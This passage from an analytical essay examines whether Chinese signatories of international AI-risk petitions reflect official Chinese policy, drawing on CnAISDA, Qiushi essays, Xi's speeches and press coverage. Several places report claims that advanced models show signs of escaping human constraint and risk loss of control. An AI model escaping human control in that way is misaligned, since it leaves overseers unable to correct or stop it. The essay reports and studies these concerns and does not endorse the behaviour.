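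Signatories also discuss AI risks in Chinese, which counts against the stronger claim that the statements are propaganda and that nobody in China means them. Logogram rejects that claim because most of its sources are in Chinese, many of them speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Huang is the only signatory among the three scientists in that article, but other signatories have similar records. Yao spoke about deception and loss of control at Tsinghua, Xue discussed self-improving AI with Yicai, and Zeng's warning of extinction made a headline on a Chinese news site. In May 2026 Tsinghua AIR published a Chinese account of the London meeting with Yao's and Zhang Ya-Qin's names in its headline.

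They have said much less in Chinese about the petitions themselves. Only Zeng and Huang are known to have defended one, the pause letter. Zhang Ya-Qin echoed the extinction statement without mentioning that he had signed it. Perhaps nobody asked him, or perhaps an American petition was awkward to bring up. This reticence would make sense if the signatures were mainly for foreign readers, but the warnings were clearly for Chinese readers too. An official campaign to reassure foreigners would probably also have recruited more people, yet DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese developers that foreigners worry about most, are missing from the lists.

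The last reading concerns officials more than scientists. According to Logogram, experts in China generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. A prominent signature therefore suggests that the signatory thought the request was within bounds. The best-known signatories were evidently right, since they have kept their posts or gained new ones. Xi Jinping publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a 2024 letter, after Yao had signed the first two IDAIS statements. The letter was not about AI risk, but it is hard to imagine Xi sending it if those signatures had been considered an offence. This is good evidence that officials tolerate the signatures, but showing that they favour the requests would require finding those requests in official texts.

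### CnAISDA and the signatories' advisory roles

Yao, Xue and Zeng hold leading roles in CnAISDA, but this may not amount to official recognition of their views. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or budget, and no sign that it tested models as the British and American institutes do. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Fu Ying, the former vice minister, wrote that it was "established with government support", but it is unclear which part of the government supports it.

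Singer and colleagues think this backing comes mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. They point out that the English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. Accounts of the February 2025 launch in Paris differ in a similar way. Singer and colleagues give the event's title as "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", whereas Guangming Net's *"人工智能技术及其应用进展"专题边会在巴黎举行*, a Chinese report on what appears to be the same event, gives its theme as progress in AI technology and its applications.

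The desire to reassure foreigners therefore explains the organisation better than it explains its members. Even so, the proposal that CnAISDA presented in Paris mentions "catastrophic or existential risks" in both its English and Chinese versions. The English version calls for early warning thresholds for dangerous systems, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. Both versions also call for scientific agreement on red lines, and CnAISDA presented them seven months before the red lines call was published.

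Singer and colleagues call the founders "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until a government takes it up. They see signs of influence in a Politburo study session of April 2025, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But they consider it an open question whether the group can change policy at home. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* offers another explanation for China's growing attention to risk, the rapid advance of AI itself. Officials can reach the same conclusion as the scientists by reading about the same systems.

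Xue's career suggests that committee work matters more than petitions. In 2021, the advisory body he chaired published China's ethical norms for AI, which already included the principle that AI must always remain under human control. He had access to officials long before he signed the red lines call, and that access is one reason an organiser would want his name.

MIRI's memo on "promising signals" from China lists Zeng's two 2023 signatures alongside speeches by Xi and the premier, Li Qiang. A speech by Xi commits the government to a form of words, whereas Zeng signed only for himself. The memo is a useful collection of quotations, but the signatures in it are evidence that China has scientists who want limits, not that its government would accept them. The memo also dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months after the launch in Paris.

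### Have official texts adopted any of the requests?

Some of the starkest official language on AI risk appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an author writing as Qing Yuan says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint (脱离人类约束的迹象). Qing adds that AI could develop unexpected goals during an "intelligence explosion" and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, Qiushi's website repeated the passage word for word in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently stood by it.

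Qing's essay in Qiushi does not have the force of law, and it mentions none of the four statements. The table compares the requests in those statements with the closest official wording.

| Statement | Closest official wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | none found | any halt to training |
| Extinction statement | AI might threaten human survival (Qiushi, 2026) | a ranking with pandemics and nuclear war |
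| Red lines call | "uncrossable" safety red lines (Qiushi, 2026) | a list, a deadline and means of enforcement |
| Superintelligence statement | none found | any prohibition |

The red lines call comes closest to Qing's position, but the shared term is weak evidence that Qing borrowed from it. Chinese officials have long used "red line" for limits in other fields, such as the minimum area of farmland the country must keep. Qing does not specify any AI red lines, and asks in the same sentence for room for industry to experiment. Qing also wants countries to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and climate warnings, because broad agreement will be hard to reach soon, whereas the red lines campaign put the most dangerous uses first.

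Enforcement is another obstacle. Chatham House, the London think tank, argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. It also says the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by treaty. Professors in Beijing can call for "robust enforcement mechanisms" without having to decide who would inspect Chinese laboratories.

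Both governments have given some backing to one of the campaign's examples. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. This was ten months before the red lines call, so the call cannot have influenced them. In July 2023 China's United Nations ambassador, Zhang Jun, partly supported another example when he told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng spoke at the same meeting, though nothing suggests that either man took the idea from the other.

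A Party decision of July 2024, which called for a system of AI safety supervision, partly resembles the extinction statement. According to Singer and colleagues, the decision put this goal in the context of major public safety issues such as pandemics, and the statement also compares AI risk to pandemics. But the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, not human survival. Qing's essay in Qiushi mentions survival in only one sentence and gives more space to faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and poorer countries' lack of computing power.

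Chinese policy moved in the opposite direction from the pause letter. China published strict draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, weeks after the letter, but the final version in July was looser and called for equal emphasis on development and security. According to Singer and colleagues, economic growth was a more pressing concern for the leadership after the pandemic.

The same balance appears in Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He warned of loss of control, but he also compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. People's Daily explained the metaphor in *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* (2026) and *读懂人工智能的"千里马之喻"* (2026), which quotes Xi as saying that China always gives development and security equal weight. Zeng's advice to slow down a little is compatible with this position if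 AI is not developing steadily, but a prohibition would be much harder to reconcile with it.

A week after Xi's speech, Zhong Yan discussed the break-in at Hugging Face on Qiushi's website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong accepted that loss of control was a real risk but wrote that the answer was "by no means" (决不是) to refuse to develop and use AI. None of the four statements calls for that, so Zhong did not directly reject any of them. On whether AI might escape control, the article cites Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the sceptic Yann LeCun, but no Chinese scientist. If the Chinese signatories had become the Party's preferred authorities on the subject, the article would probably have cited at least one of them.

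Regulation may matter more than essays. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and that a national standards committee had produced a third version of its AI safety framework. By October, experts were also drafting possible AI laws. If China adopts binding limits, they will probably come through this kind of regulatory work, where outsiders can't easily see a scientist's influence.

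### How the press reported the statements

Chinese outlets did not always soften the requests. On 29 March 2023 the technology outlet Founder Park covered the pause letter under the headline *千人联名叫停 AI 研究？是个好问题，但更像一场行为艺术* ("A thousand people call for a halt to AI research? A good question, but more like performance art"). Founder Park exaggerated the request in this headline and dismissed the affair as a "farce" (闹剧) in the summary.

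Wenhui Bao was more exact. Shen used the ordinary word for "pause" (暂停) and kept both the GPT-4 threshold and the six-month minimum, though she applied the pause to research and development (研发) as well as training. She mentioned more than a thousand signatories and identified Zeng as the Chinese one, but did not say that Cai Hengjin and several others in China had also signed.

China Daily called the superintelligence request a temporary prohibition, putting only the word "prohibition" in quotation marks. The newspaper added "temporary", which makes the request sound milder, since the text quoted in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date.

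China Daily's wording is no sign of censorship, because outlets elsewhere were no more careful. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, put "caution" in the headline of *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) and "an end to the development" of such systems in the first sentence. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) has "halt" in the headline and "pause" in the text. Even the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, described the request as a "moratorium" in its newsletter.

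Chinese journalists can also be precise about such requests. Zhang Jing of the Shanghai outlet The Paper explained in *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信* (2026) that "Pacing the Frontier" contained no explicit call for a slowdown or pause.

People's Daily ran its interview with Zeng among its opinion pieces, as a conversation with one of the paper's commentators, and introduced him as the head of Beijing-AISI and a researcher at the Academy of Sciences. Its editors evidently considered the dangers of superintelligence a suitable subject for a national readership and Zeng a suitable person to explain them, so the topic is unlikely to be forbidden. But neither People's Daily nor China Daily, which also published him, endorsed a prohibition by doing so. People's Daily has separate columns for its own positions, including editorials, and China Daily added a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily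 its own.

### Why the lists give no percentage

Nobody can calculate from these lists what share of Chinese scientists supports any of the requests. Eight mainland scholars signed the red lines call, which would be 80% of those invited if the organisers had asked ten, but only 2% if they had asked 400. The organisers have not published how many people they invited, and even a high acceptance rate would describe only the people they chose to ask. Anyone could sign the two Future of Life Institute texts, so for those the comparable number is how many Chinese scientists considered signing, which is also unknown.

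Dividing the number of signatories by the number of scientists in China would be worse, because it would count everybody who never saw a statement as an opponent. It would also be hard to decide whom to include, since the signatories range from AI researchers to a neurobiologist and a scholar of public policy.

A count of signatures leaves out some people who take the danger seriously but are not known to have signed anything. One is Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's centre for international security, who called in April 2025 for Chinese and American cooperation on "the existential risks of AI", as MIRI notes. Another is Yang (2025) of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose paper *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* compared scientific proposals for preventing a catastrophe and reported that academics disagree about the problems superintelligence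 raises.

The lists could understate or overstate support. Some sympathetic scientists may not sign because they are wary of foreign campaigns. Other people, particularly at Tsinghua, may sign because of prestige or personal connections, even though they care less about the subject. The names alone do not show which effect is larger.

The signatures can refute a sweeping claim about Chinese opinion. When the superintelligence statement came out, Asia Times described its supporters as "mostly Western" and contrasted their worries with Chinese discourse. That is a fair description of the list, but Yao had signed it and had been giving similar warnings in China for more than a year, so the worry was not only Western. Finding out whether it is less common in China than in the West would take a survey that draws its respondents at random and reports how many declined to answer, and the online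 questionnaire of April 2023 did neither.
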